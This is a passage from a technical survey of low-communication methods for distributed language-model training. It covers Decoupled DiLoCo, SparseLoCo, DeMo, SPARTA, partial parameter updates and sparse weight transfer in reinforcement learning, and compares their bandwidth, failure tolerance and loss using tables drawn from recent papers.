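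The grace window matters when chips differ in speed. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of Google's TPUs, which left the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest. When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, only 84% of the available time went into useful steps. With a quorum of one and no grace window, that share rose to 100%, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 without losing any time.

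### Simulated and measured results

Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, gives three headline comparisons. Two of them come from simulations.

| Measure | Data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed across eight data centers | 198 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s | simulation |
| Share of time spent on useful training, with frequent failures | 27% | 88% | simulation |
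| Average benchmark score | 64.4% | 64.1% | trained models |

The bandwidth figures are the speeds at which chips training a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps would spend 95% of their time computing. Decoupled DiLoCo's figure includes compression to 4 bits. Without compression, the method would need 3.3 Gbit/s. Synchronising less often and overlapping the exchanges therefore reduce the requirement by a factor of 60, and compression reduces it by another factor of 4.

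The failure figures assume 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails every 26 seconds. The 27% is for a system that stops until it has replaced the failed chips. Many modern systems are elastic, which means that they continue on the remaining chips after a short pause. The paper simulates those as well:

| Method | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
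|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, not elastic | 72% | 57% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism, elastic | 88% | 80% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 96% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 98% | 93% | 86% |

The advantage over elastic training at 1.2 million chips is 88% to 58%. Eight learners do about as well as a single elastic system with an eighth as many chips, because a failure interrupts only the learner it occurs in.

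The assumed failure rate also looks high. Meta's recent runs had one interruption every 54,000 GPU-hours, or about six years per GPU. At that rate, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have about as many failures as 200,000 chips in the simulation. With 200,000 simulated chips, elastic data parallelism keeps 80 to 88% of its time and eight learners keep 96 to 98%. This comparison is rough, since the chips differ and the two companies may count interruptions differently, but the benefit would probably be much smaller than in the headline figures.

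The benchmark scores come from real training runs, some of which imitated failures by removing learners or shrinking batches. With the failures expected of 1.2 million chips, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on vision benchmarks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for elastic data parallelism. In shorter runs without failures, text scores were also about equal, but vision scores were lower with Decoupled DiLoCo, by 2.1 points for a 5-billion-parameter model and 0.9 for a 9-billion-parameter one. Mixture-of-experts models did about as well with Decoupled DiLoCo as with data parallelism, although each learner could balance the load on its experts only across its own tokens.

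### The cost of adding learners

Charles and colleagues made the most careful measurements of how DiLoCo's quality depends on the number of learners. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using 20 tokens per parameter and H = 30, and tuned the learning rates and batch size for each combination of model size and number of learners. They then used the patterns in these results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than data parallelism's.

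| Parameters | 1 learner | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Adding learners raises the loss, but by less in larger models. A single learner does slightly better than data parallelism at every model size, although it has no other learners to exchange data with. It differs from ordinary training only in the outer optimiser's update every 30 steps, so some of DiLoCo's good results come from better optimisation rather than from how it divides the work.

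The penalty may not keep shrinking beyond 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses for each number of learners. The curves for four learners and for data parallelism cross at around 4 billion parameters, so four learners should have had the lower loss at 10 billion. In the actual run, their loss was still 0.3% higher than with data parallelism, about the same gap as at 2.4 billion, although the prediction for two learners held. The settings for the 10-billion-parameter model may have been slightly off, since Charles and colleagues did not tune them directly.

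A small difference in loss can correspond to a lot of compute. In these experiments, the loss under data parallelism scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.095. Compute grows with the square of the number of parameters when the number of tokens grows in proportion, so the loss scaled as compute to the power −0.048. Eight learners would need about 1.25 times as much compute to make up for the 1.1% penalty in loss at 2.4 billion parameters.

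Epoch AI estimates that going from one learner to eight slows training by a factor of 1.5. This figure is higher partly because a single learner is a stronger baseline than data parallelism. The same comparison on the 2.4-billion-parameter runs alone gives a factor of about 1.35. The slowdown for eight learners and models of a few billion parameters is therefore probably between 25 and 50%. Estimates for thousands of learners are much less certain because they extrapolate far beyond these tests.

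DiLoCo can offset part of this penalty by shortening training time, because it works well with larger batches. In these experiments, the best batch size grew in proportion to the number of learners raised to the power 0.34, so it doubled when the number of learners rose from one to eight. A run with larger batches needs fewer steps, so a developer with enough chips can finish it sooner.

Synchronising less often also raised the loss, except that H = 1 had the highest loss. The increase was slight in the larger models, even with H = 300. DiLoCo also performed comparably to data parallelism when Charles and colleagues trained on 16 times as many tokens, which is closer to how developers train models today.

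Not everyone has obtained such good results. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, applied a version of DiLoCo to nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source system for training a chatbot. According to Douillard, Rush and colleagues, after pre-training the resulting models were already worse than those trained with data parallelism, and later training did not close the gap. They conclude that DiLoCo has to match data parallelism in pre-training for the final model to be as good.

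A better local optimiser may reduce the penalty. MuLoCo, a 2025 variant by Thérien and colleagues, uses Muon instead of AdamW for the local steps and compresses the outer gradients. Muon has also worked better than AdamW with large batches and with gradients one step old, which makes it a natural choice for learners that synchronise rarely. Douillard, Rush and colleagues suggest MuLoCo as a way to compress outer gradients below 4 bits, since their own 2-bit attempt raised the loss by 32%.

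### Training across distant data centers

Google has also tested Decoupled DiLoCo over real long-distance links. It trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 Gbit/s. At these speeds, sending the model's 24 GB of 16-bit gradients takes 38 to 96 seconds. Sending one of 24 equal fragments takes 1.6 to 4 seconds, and the learners can keep computing during the transfer. Training steps took about as long as when all the learners were in one data center.

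Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company that planned to use data parallelism across regions would reserve more bandwidth for it. NVIDIA used conventional training for its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on about 3,000 GPUs in two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart, and reached over 96% of the speed of a single site. DiLoCo's main advantage is therefore that it works over cheap or spare connections, including ones available for only part of a run.

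Google tested this possibility by adding learners to a run whenever extra chips were available. The runs all used the same total compute, and did half of the training while they had the extra chips. With three times as many extra chips as regular ones, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the normal time and data parallelism in 80%. With a quarter as many extra chips as regular ones, Decoupled DiLoCo took 90% of the normal time, while data parallelism took 107% because bringing the new chips up to date took more time than those chips saved. The models scored about the same on benchmarks in every case.

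Even much longer distances would add little delay. Suppose a developer trains a model with 32 billion parameters at two sites 9,000 miles apart, connected by a 25 Gbit/s link. A signal needs at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far through fiber, but bandwidth is the tighter limit. The model's 16-bit gradients take up 64 GB, so sending them once takes about 20 seconds. If the sites exchanged gradients after every step, the chips would spend most of their time waiting unless each step lasted much longer than 20 seconds. Exchanging them every 100 steps would add an average of 0.2 seconds per step, and the sites could hide even that delay by computing during the exchange.

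## Sending only a small share of each update

DiLoCo learners synchronise rarely, but in each exchange they still send a number for every parameter. Developers have tried to shrink these exchanges in three ways:

- Each machine computes a change to every parameter but sends only the largest changes, as in DeMo and SparseLoCo.
- The machines average a small random selection of their weights at a time, as in SPARTA.
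- Each machine trains only some of the parameters and keeps the rest frozen until the next exchange. These are called partial parameter updates.

In pre-training, almost every parameter changes at every step, so sending less means delaying or losing some of the changes. (In reinforcement learning, many weights often stay the same.)

### Top-k selection and error feedback

The usual way to choose what to send is top-k selection, which keeps the k entries of the update that are furthest from zero. The density is the share of entries that a machine sends, so sending 1 of every 100 gives a density of 1%.

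Simply discarding the rest does harm. Suppose a model has four parameters, a learner may send one number per round, and its update is always (7, 6, −5, 1). It would send the 7 every time, and the other three parameters would never change. Error feedback prevents this. The learner keeps whatever it did not send and adds it to the next update:

| Round | New update | Update plus what was held back | Sent | Held back |
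|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 6, −5, 1 | 7, 6, −5, 1 | 7, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, −5, 1 |
| 2 | 7, 6, −5, 1 | 7, 12, −10, 2 | 0, 12, 0, 0 | 7, 0, −10, 2 |
| 3 | 7, 6, −5, 1 | 14, 6, −15, 3 | 0, 0, −15, 0 | 14, 6, 0, 3 |

After three rounds, three of the four parameters have changed. The amounts the learner has sent and those it still holds add up to (21, 18, −15, 3), three times the update, so nothing is lost. But some of it arrives late, after the weights have changed, as with the stale gradients described earlier. The learner must also store one more number per parameter.

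### Positions cost bits too

Each number has to be sent with its position in the update, so that the receiver can apply it to the right parameter. Identifying one position out of 72 billion takes 37 bits. Developers therefore cut the update into chunks and choose the largest entries within each one. In a chunk of 4,096 entries, a position takes only 12 bits, because 2¹² is 4,096.

The order of the entries does not matter, so a learner can list them from first to last and send only the gaps between them, which takes fewer bits. For 64 entries out of 4,096, the theoretical minimum is 7.4 bits per position. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a code that came within about half a bit of the minimum for chunks with 32, 128 or 256 chosen entries. A learner can instead send one bit for every entry to mark whether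 it is included, which takes fewer bits than sending 12-bit positions when more than a twelfth of the entries are included.

A carelessly designed sparse exchange can be slower than a full one. *FlexDeMo* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small language model on two servers joined by a 100 Mbit/s link. A step took 11.4 seconds with full synchronisation and 1.0 seconds when the servers sent 1 number from each chunk of 128. With 32 numbers from each chunk, a quarter of the entries, a step took 21.3 seconds. Sending the positions of the selected numbers probably accounts for part of the extra time.

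If the machines choose entries at random, they don't need to send any positions, because they can all generate the same selection from a shared starting number. But random entries are much less useful than the largest ones. When Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model and sent 3% of the entries in each update, the final loss was 2.98 with random selection and 2.70 with top-k.

### Fewer bits per number

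Quantisation means storing each number in fewer bits, with less precision. With 2 bits, a number can take only four values. In SparseLoCo, the learner sorts the numbers it will send into four bins by value. It then sends each number's bin and a short table of the bin averages. If a bin contains 5, 6 and 7, the receiver reads all three as 6. Error feedback keeps the differences of −1, 0 and 1, so the learner can correct them later.

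Quantisation alone can reduce 16-bit traffic by at most a factor of 16, since every number needs at least one bit. Sparsity has no such limit, but it adds positions. With both, the average traffic is

bits per parameter = density × (bits per value + bits per position)

Sending 1 entry in 64, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position, takes 0.22 bits per parameter.

Sarfi and colleagues found that SparseLoCo reached the same loss, 2.70, with 2-bit, 3-bit and 32-bit values. With 1-bit values, training failed and the loss was 4.79. They say error feedback is why SparseLoCo works with 2-bit values, which had worked badly in Decoupled DiLoCo.

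### DeMo and DisTrO

In August 2024, the company Nous Research announced a family of optimisers called DisTrO. It reported training a 1.2-billion-parameter model with 857 times less traffic than ordinary data parallelism, but did not explain how. Later that year, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, published a method based on the same line of work. DeMo stands for decoupled momentum. Its workers communicate at every step:

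1. Each worker adds its new gradient to its own momentum, a running total of past gradients.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses.
3. It sends the strengths of the k strongest patterns in each block.
4. It subtracts all or part of what it sent from its own momentum.
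5. Each worker averages the patterns it receives, turns them back into ordinary numbers, and moves every weight up or down by a fixed amount according to the sign.

The momentum also serves as the error-feedback store, so DeMo needs no extra memory for one. Without the subtraction in step 4, workers kept selecting the same patterns and the model learned much less well.

A wave pattern covers a whole block, so a single number in the message can change all 4,096 parameters. DeMo did better with this transform than without it. Random patterns, redrawn at every step, did slightly better still but took more computation. The benefit therefore probably comes from spreading each change over many parameters, and wave patterns are just a way to do that with less computation.

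Peng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with 64 H100s:

| Method | Sent per GPU per step | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, full synchronisation | 2,417 MB | 43% | 51% | 68% |
| DeMo, k = 32 | 110 MB | 48% | 55% | 70% |
| DeMo, k = 16 | 55 MB | 47% | 53% | 70% |
| DeMo, k = 2 | 7 MB | 44% | 51% | 69% |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 3 MB | 41% | 52% | 69% |

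With k = 32, DeMo sends 1 number in 128, but traffic falls only by a factor of 22. This works out to about 12 bytes for each number sent, compared with 2 bytes in ordinary synchronisation. Most of the 12 bytes probably record the number's position.

The benchmark scores make DeMo look better than it is, because AdamW used standard learning rates that nobody had tuned for this test. When Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW carefully on a 300-million-parameter model, it reached a lower loss than DeMo in the same number of steps. DeMo therefore sends less data but learns somewhat more slowly per step.

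The table also leaves out how much data each GPU receives. In an all-reduce, this amount does not grow much with the number of workers, but in DeMo each worker receives a separate message from every other worker. With 64 workers and k = 32, each would receive 7 GB per step, more than in an ordinary all-reduce. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend using DeMo across a small number of data centers, after each has combined its own gradients in the usual way.

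### Later tests of DeMo

DeMo originally required every accelerator to hold the whole model. FlexDeMo removes this requirement by dividing the model among the accelerators in each server and compressing only the traffic between servers. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare DeMo's way of choosing entries with three simpler ones: choosing at random, taking every nth entry, and sending everything every nth step, as in DiLoCo.

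The best way to choose which entries to send depended on the task. For a translation model, random selection of a half or a quarter of the entries gave the lowest loss, with DeMo second. For an image classifier, DeMo did best and random selection did poorly. For a 1-billion-parameter language model, DeMo sending 1 entry in 32 did best, random selection came second, and taking every nth entry made training unstable.

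AdamW with full synchronisation did worse on the language model than every version of DeMo and random selection. This result is probably due more to the baseline than to compression. The run used only two servers and 10,000 steps, and AdamW had standard settings. Peng and colleagues had found AdamW ahead once they tuned it. DeToNATION is therefore better evidence about which entries to send than about whether sending fewer helps a model learn.

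### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo's rare exchanges with top-k selection. Each round goes as follows:

1. As in DiLoCo, each learner takes H local steps with AdamW and computes its outer gradient.
2. It adds the outer gradient to its error-feedback store, after multiplying the old contents of the store by 0.95.
3. It cuts the result into chunks of 4,096 numbers and selects the k largest in each.
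4. It rounds these to 2 bits, sends them with their positions, and subtracts what it sent from the store.
5. Every learner averages all the messages and applies the result to the shared weights, without outer momentum.

Dividing the update into chunks means each position takes fewer bits to send, and lets each chip within a learner compress its part of the model separately. SparseLoCo doesn't use DeMo's wave patterns, because they raised its loss from 2.72 to 2.75, though they had helped DeMo slightly.

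Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model, with eight learners and 10 billion tokens. The total in this table is the combined size of one learner's messages over the whole run.

| Method | Density | Exchanges | Size of one message | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, data parallelism | 100% | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 100% | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
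| DeMo | 0.78% | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 0.78% | 163 | 5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

At 3% density, SparseLoCo came very close to the loss of data parallelism while sending about 890 times less data. It also had a lower loss than DiLoCo, which sent 30 times as much data as SparseLoCo.

Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that DeMo beat DiLoCo when both reduced traffic by similar amounts. The results do not necessarily conflict, because DiLoCo sent more than three times as much data as DeMo in the comparison above. But in both papers the developers of a competing method chose DiLoCo's settings, so its ranking is less certain than it appears in either paper.

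### Error feedback in place of outer momentum

The error-feedback store turns out to do much the same work as DiLoCo's outer momentum. The two formulas are almost identical:

- outer momentum: new total = μ × old total + outer gradient
- error feedback: new store = β × old store + outer gradient − what the learner sends

If a learner sends only a small share of each update, its store is nearly a running total of its recent outer gradients. DiLoCo computes its total from the average of all the learners' outer gradients, whereas each SparseLoCo learner has its own store. For plain momentum, the two approaches are equivalent because the average of the separate totals equals the total of the averages.

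To test whether momentum still works when a learner keeps removing its largest entries, Sarfi and colleagues ran four versions of DiLoCo, all of which still sent every entry:

| Version of DiLoCo | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard outer momentum | 2.760 |
| Separate momentum for each learner | 2.759 |
| Separate momentum, with the largest 25% removed after each round | 2.761 |
| No outer momentum | 2.868 |

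Removing the largest entries therefore did almost no harm, while removing momentum altogether clearly did.

This also helps explain why simply adding top-k to DiLoCo fails. Sarfi and colleagues tried it with and without error feedback, and in both cases the loss rose sharply at low densities. They suspect that outer momentum keeps repeating the few large entries that are sent. With μ = 0.9, an entry sent once moves its weight by a total of ten times the entry's size, before scaling by the outer learning rate. A full exchange can correct an overshoot in the next round, but in a sparse exchange the correction has to wait until it is large enough to be selected.

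Momentum may also explain how sending less can produce a better model. If SparseLoCo sends everything, its store of unsent updates is empty after every round, and the method becomes DiLoCo without outer momentum. If it sends almost nothing, the learners share little of what they learn. If it sends an amount between these extremes, the learners share enough while the store still works like momentum.

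Choosing the largest entries must also help, because random selection leaves a full store too but gave worse results than sending everything. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that picking the largest keeps the most important changes and reduces interference between learners.

### How density depends on the number of local steps

The best density rises as learners synchronise less often. These are the losses of the 512-million-parameter model with eight learners:

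| Density | H = 15 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78% | 2.79 | 2.97 | 3.09 |
| 1.56% | 2.74 | 2.89 | 3.02 |
| 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.96 |
| 6.25% | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| 12.5% | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.85 |
| 25% | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| DiLoCo, 100% | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.87 |

To beat DiLoCo, SparseLoCo needs a density of about 1.5% at H = 15, rising to about 6% at H = 50 and 12.5% at H = 100. A developer therefore cannot combine the largest saving from infrequent exchanges with the largest saving from sparse ones.

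For roughly the same number of bytes, frequent small messages worked better than infrequent large ones. Sending 0.78% of the update every 15 steps gave a loss of 2.79, compared with 2.83 for 3.12% every 50 steps and 2.94 for 6.25% every 100 steps.

Sarfi and colleagues attribute the higher densities to the larger number of training examples behind each outer gradient, which should affect more of the parameters. The short runs may also have contributed. With H = 100, there were only 24 exchanges, so at 0.78% density a learner could send at most 19% of its entries during the run. Longer training would give the remaining entries more chances to be sent. A test with twice as many tokens still had only about 20 exchanges, because it used H = 250. In that test, SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo at densities of 25% and 50%, but not at 12.5%.

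SparseLoCo kept its advantage over DiLoCo with more learners. At H = 50, going from 8 to 32 learners raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.81 to 2.93, and SparseLoCo's from 2.79 to 2.88 at 6.25% density. In a small mixture-of-experts model, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.741 at 3% density, compared with 2.739 for AdamW and 2.803 for DiLoCo.

The largest controlled comparison used models with 2 billion parameters, 16 learners, H = 50 and a density of 6.25%. The loss was 2.34 with data parallelism, 2.36 with SparseLoCo and 2.37 with DiLoCo. SparseLoCo would need about 20% more compute to match the loss of data parallelism, based on the relation between loss and compute in Charles and colleagues' experiments. This estimate is rough, because rounding the losses to two decimals alone could move it by about 10 percentage points either way.

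Compressing the updates took only 0.03% extra computation. With a 300 Mbit/s limit between learners, the 512-million-parameter model reached DiLoCo's final loss about two hours earlier. SparseLoCo can also send the model in fragments, as Streaming DiLoCo does. Dividing a 1-billion-parameter model into three fragments reduced peak traffic by a factor of three and left the loss at 2.51.

### The size of one update for 72 billion parameters

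Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. They sent 64 of every 4,096 entries, a density of 1.56%, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. The size of an update follows from these settings:

1. 72 billion × 64 ÷ 4,096 = 1.125 billion entries.
2. 1.125 billion × 14 bits = 15.75 billion bits.
3. 15.75 billion ÷ 8 = 1.97 billion bytes, or about 2 GB.

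| What a learner sends | Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 60 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry, 32-bit | 32 | 288 GB | 10.7 hours |
| Every entry, 16-bit | 16 | 144 GB | 5.3 hours |
| Every entry, 4-bit | 4 | 36 GB | 80 minutes |
| 1 entry in 64, 2-bit, with 12-bit positions | 0.22 | 2.0 GB | 4.4 minutes |
| The same, with the shortest possible positions | 0.15 | 1.3 GB | 2.9 minutes |

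Sending the full update would take 146 times as much data with 32-bit numbers, 73 times as much with 16-bit numbers, and 18 times as much with the 4-bit numbers that Streaming DiLoCo sends. Of the 1.97 GB sent, the positions take up 1.69 GB and the values only 0.28 GB. Lidin and colleagues kept the 12-bit positions because encoding them at close to the theoretical minimum size added significant overhead in their system.

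Downloads are larger than uploads. With 20 learners, each has to download 37 GB of updates from the other 19. The learners could instead pass a running sum of their updates around a ring, but the sum would become less sparse at each step because each learner selects different entries. If 20 learners chose their entries independently, 27% of the entries in the final sum would be non-zero.

The advantage over a full exchange therefore shrinks as more learners join. In a ring all-reduce, each learner receives at most twice the size of the full update, however many learners there are. With separate sparse messages, each learner would receive as much data as in a 16-bit all-reduce once there were about 146 learners, and as much as in a 4-bit all-reduce once there were about 37. To keep the advantage, larger groups would have to combine updates locally first or find a better way to add up sparse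 messages.

Lidin and colleagues used H = 30 and up to 20 learners, which is also close to the point where SparseLoCo lost its advantage over DiLoCo in small models. For the 512-million-parameter model with 16 learners and the same density, SparseLoCo's loss at H = 15 was 2.76, slightly better than DiLoCo's 2.77. At H = 50 it was 2.92, clearly worse than DiLoCo's 2.87. The 72-billion-parameter run had thousands of exchanges, which probably made the low density less harmful, but nobody trained the same model with full synchronisation for comparison.

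### SPARTA

SPARTA, short for Sparse Parameter Averaging for Reduced-communication Training, shares parameters instead of updates. Each machine trains its own copy of the model with an ordinary optimiser. At every step, the machines pick a small random set of parameters, such as 0.5%, and replace each one with its average across the machines. The other parameters stay as they are, so the copies never become identical. At the end of training, the machines average all the parameters to produce the final model.

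For example, suppose one weight is 8 on the first machine and 10 on the second. If it is in the random set, both machines continue with 9; otherwise, the values may drift further apart. At 0.5% per step, the machines average each weight about once every 200 steps, so total traffic is the same as for a full exchange every 200 steps. SPARTA spreads this traffic evenly over time, which reduces peak traffic.

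EXO Labs' *SPARTA* describes the first tests, which used a model with 124 million parameters and two to eight machines. With two machines, the model's prediction error was similar to that under full synchronisation. When the machines exchanged 0.5% per step, the correlation between their weights reached 0.9 after about 1,000 steps. Exchanging 0.5% only every 20 steps cut traffic to 1/4,000 of that under full synchronisation and caused little harm. Training became unstable with much longer gaps.

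EXO Labs also combined SPARTA with DiLoCo. The learners averaged a few weights during their local steps and still made a full exchange every H steps, which lowered the loss compared with DiLoCo alone. Beton, Howes and colleagues reported in a 2025 workshop paper, *Improving the Efficiency of Distributed Training using Sparse Parameter Averaging*, that sharing 0.05% of the weights per step let the learners go 100 times as long between DiLoCo's full exchanges.

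At that rate, the small exchanges add up to one full exchange every 2,000 steps. They add little traffic to a DiLoCo run with H = 100, but make up most of the traffic if H rises to 10,000. The idea is promising for keeping learners from drifting apart, though the evidence so far comes from much smaller models than those used to test SparseLoCo.

### Training only some parameters on each machine

Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues at Apple took a different approach in *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025). Each machine holds the whole model and uses all of it in the forward pass, but updates only a fixed part. In the simplest version, they divide every feed-forward network into slices. Each machine trains one slice of each network, along with all the parameters outside these networks, and several machines train the same slice. After 100 local steps, the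 machines exchange their changes and average the changes to each parameter across the machines that trained it.

This saves memory because a machine doesn't have to store gradients or optimiser values for frozen parameters. It also saves arithmetic. Ordinary training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 of which go into computing the parameter's own gradient. A machine can skip those 2 for frozen parameters. Feed-forward networks contain about two-thirds of each layer's parameters, so freezing three-quarters of the feed-forward parameters freezes half of the layer and saves about 1 FLOP in 6. The machine still has to pass gradients back through the frozen parameters to earlier layers. When Filippova and colleagues skipped this too, gradients grew out of control.

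They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 32 H100s, treating each GPU as a separate machine:

| Method | Memory per GPU | Training tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo | 19.4 GB | 26 billion | 12.75 |
| Half of each feed-forward network | 14.9 GB | 26 billion | 12.24 |
| A quarter | 12.8 GB | 26 billion | 12.72 |
| An eighth | 11.7 GB | 26 billion | 13.59 |
| An eighth, trained for longer | 11.7 GB | 37 billion | 12.68 |
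| A quarter, plus a quarter of the attention heads | 10.4 GB | 28 billion | 12.79 |

The method reached a similar perplexity to Streaming DiLoCo with 15% fewer FLOP and up to 47% less memory. Freezing too much cancelled the benefit, because machines that trained only an eighth of each feed-forward network needed over 40% more tokens to catch up.

Despite the smaller updates, the method did not reduce traffic in these tests. Every machine needs the new values of all the parameters for its next forward pass, and the machines exchanged them with an ordinary all-reduce. Its main benefit is that machines with less memory can take part. *Model Parallelism With Subnetwork Data Parallelism* (2025) goes further by giving each machine only part of the model to store.

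Both partial updates and Streaming DiLoCo also needed 1.7 times as many tokens as data parallelism to reach the same loss. This is a larger increase than Charles and colleagues found with eight learners, probably in part because these runs used 32.

### How far compression can go

In the small models that Sarfi and colleagues tested, the loss stayed close to that of data parallelism when eight learners sent 3% of their entries every 15 steps. It rose from 2.70 to 2.74 when they sent 1.5%, and to 2.79 when they sent 0.75%. When they synchronised only every 50 steps, no density brought the loss below 2.78, so most of the remaining increase came from synchronising rarely. The tests stop at 2 billion parameters, so how these limits change with model size is unknown.

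Error feedback also forgets some changes at low densities. A SparseLoCo learner multiplies its store by 0.95 every round, so an entry loses half its value in about 14 rounds. If a parameter's outer gradient is always 1, the store builds up to at most

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20

If the entries selected from that chunk are always larger than 20, the learner never sends this entry. At a density of 1.56%, an average entry would wait 64 rounds to be sent, and by then less than 4% of its original value would be left. Storing everything permanently isn't clearly better, since old changes may no longer suit the current weights. With β = 0.999, the loss was slightly higher at 3% density and much higher at 0.78%.

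Theory gives little guidance on where the limit lies. Peng and colleagues proved an upper bound on the average size of the gradient during DeMo training. The gradient should approach zero as the model settles. If each block has M entries and k of them are sent, the part of the bound due to sparsity disappears when k = M. When k is much smaller than M and there is little momentum, that part grows roughly as √(M/k), so sending a quarter as many entries roughly doubles it.

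This part shrinks as workers join but does not disappear with longer training, so the proof does not guarantee that a small group of workers will ever reach a good model. The proof also assumes weaker momentum for longer runs, while the experiments used a strong momentum of 0.999. Sarfi and colleagues point out that earlier proofs for local steps combined with sparse messages leave out both AdamW and outer momentum. No existing result therefore predicts the lowest density at which a large language model will train well, so developers have to find it by experiment.

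## Sparse weight changes in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it after pre-training, mainly to improve reasoning, programming and tool use. The largest transfer between sites is a copy of the model's weights, and about 99% of the numbers in each new copy are the same as in the previous one. Unlike sparse updates in pre-training, sending only the changed numbers doesn't delay or lose any changes.

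### Generators and trainers

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Generators, machines that only run the model, produce rollouts, which are answers or series of actions.
2. A checker scores each rollout, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the correct one.
3. Trainers compute gradients from the scored rollouts and update the weights.
4. The trainers send the new weights to the generators.

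Rollouts are independent, so the generators don't need to exchange data with one another. They only send text to the trainers and receive weights.

The weights are by far the larger of these two flows. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model using generators that volunteers ran around the world. Each batch had 4,096 answers of at most about 32,000 tokens each, so at 4 bytes per token, its text took up at most 0.5 GB. The weights took up 62 GB, and every generator needed its own copy.

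The generators also did about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the trainers. In a run like this, more than 80% of the computation can therefore be done on machines with no fast links between them, if the new weights reach them in time.

Sending a full copy of a model within a data center is manageable. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI can update a trillion-parameter model on thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds. But *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a model of that size takes 87.5 minutes to travel between two of Amazon's cloud regions, where each server's connection peaked at 5 Gbit/s.

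### Why most stored weights stay the same

Trainers usually keep a 32-bit copy of each weight, while generators use a 16-bit version in the BF16 format. This format has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. From 1 to 2, neighbouring values are 0.0078 apart. The gaps shrink for smaller weights, but they are always between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight's size.

Updates in reinforcement learning are usually much smaller than these gaps. The optimiser Adam typically moves a weight by at most about the learning rate, a setting that scales every update. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) used a learning rate of 0.000003 in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, and found that training became unstable above about 0.000005.

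Suppose a weight is 0.0234375, which BF16 can store exactly. The next value up is 0.0235596. If every update adds 0.000003, the two copies change as follows:

| Updates so far | 32-bit copy | BF16 copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0234375 | 0.0234375 |
| 1 | 0.0234405 | 0.0234375 |
| 20 | 0.0234975 | 0.0234375 |
| 21 | 0.0235005 | 0.0235596 |

The generators' copy stays the same for the first 20 updates. At the 21st, the 32-bit copy passes the midpoint between two adjacent BF16 values, and the generators' copy changes by about 40 times the size of a single update.

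The 32-bit copy therefore preserves the small changes until they add up to one large enough to alter the BF16 value. If the trainers stored only BF16 weights, rounding would return this weight to 0.0234375 after every update. In practice, successive updates often have opposite signs and partly cancel before the BF16 value changes.

The example also gives a rough idea of how many weights should change. If the 32-bit values are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, about 2.5% of the weights of this size will cross a boundary at each update. Miahi and Belilovsky made a cautious estimate of 2 to 5% based on the sizes of real weights, and measured about 1%.

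The gradients themselves are not sparse, since about 99% of their entries are non-zero. Hu and colleagues confirmed that the number format makes the difference by counting the weights that changed per step in a model with 30 billion parameters:

| Format | Weights that change |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16 | 2.4% |
| BF16 | 0.6% |
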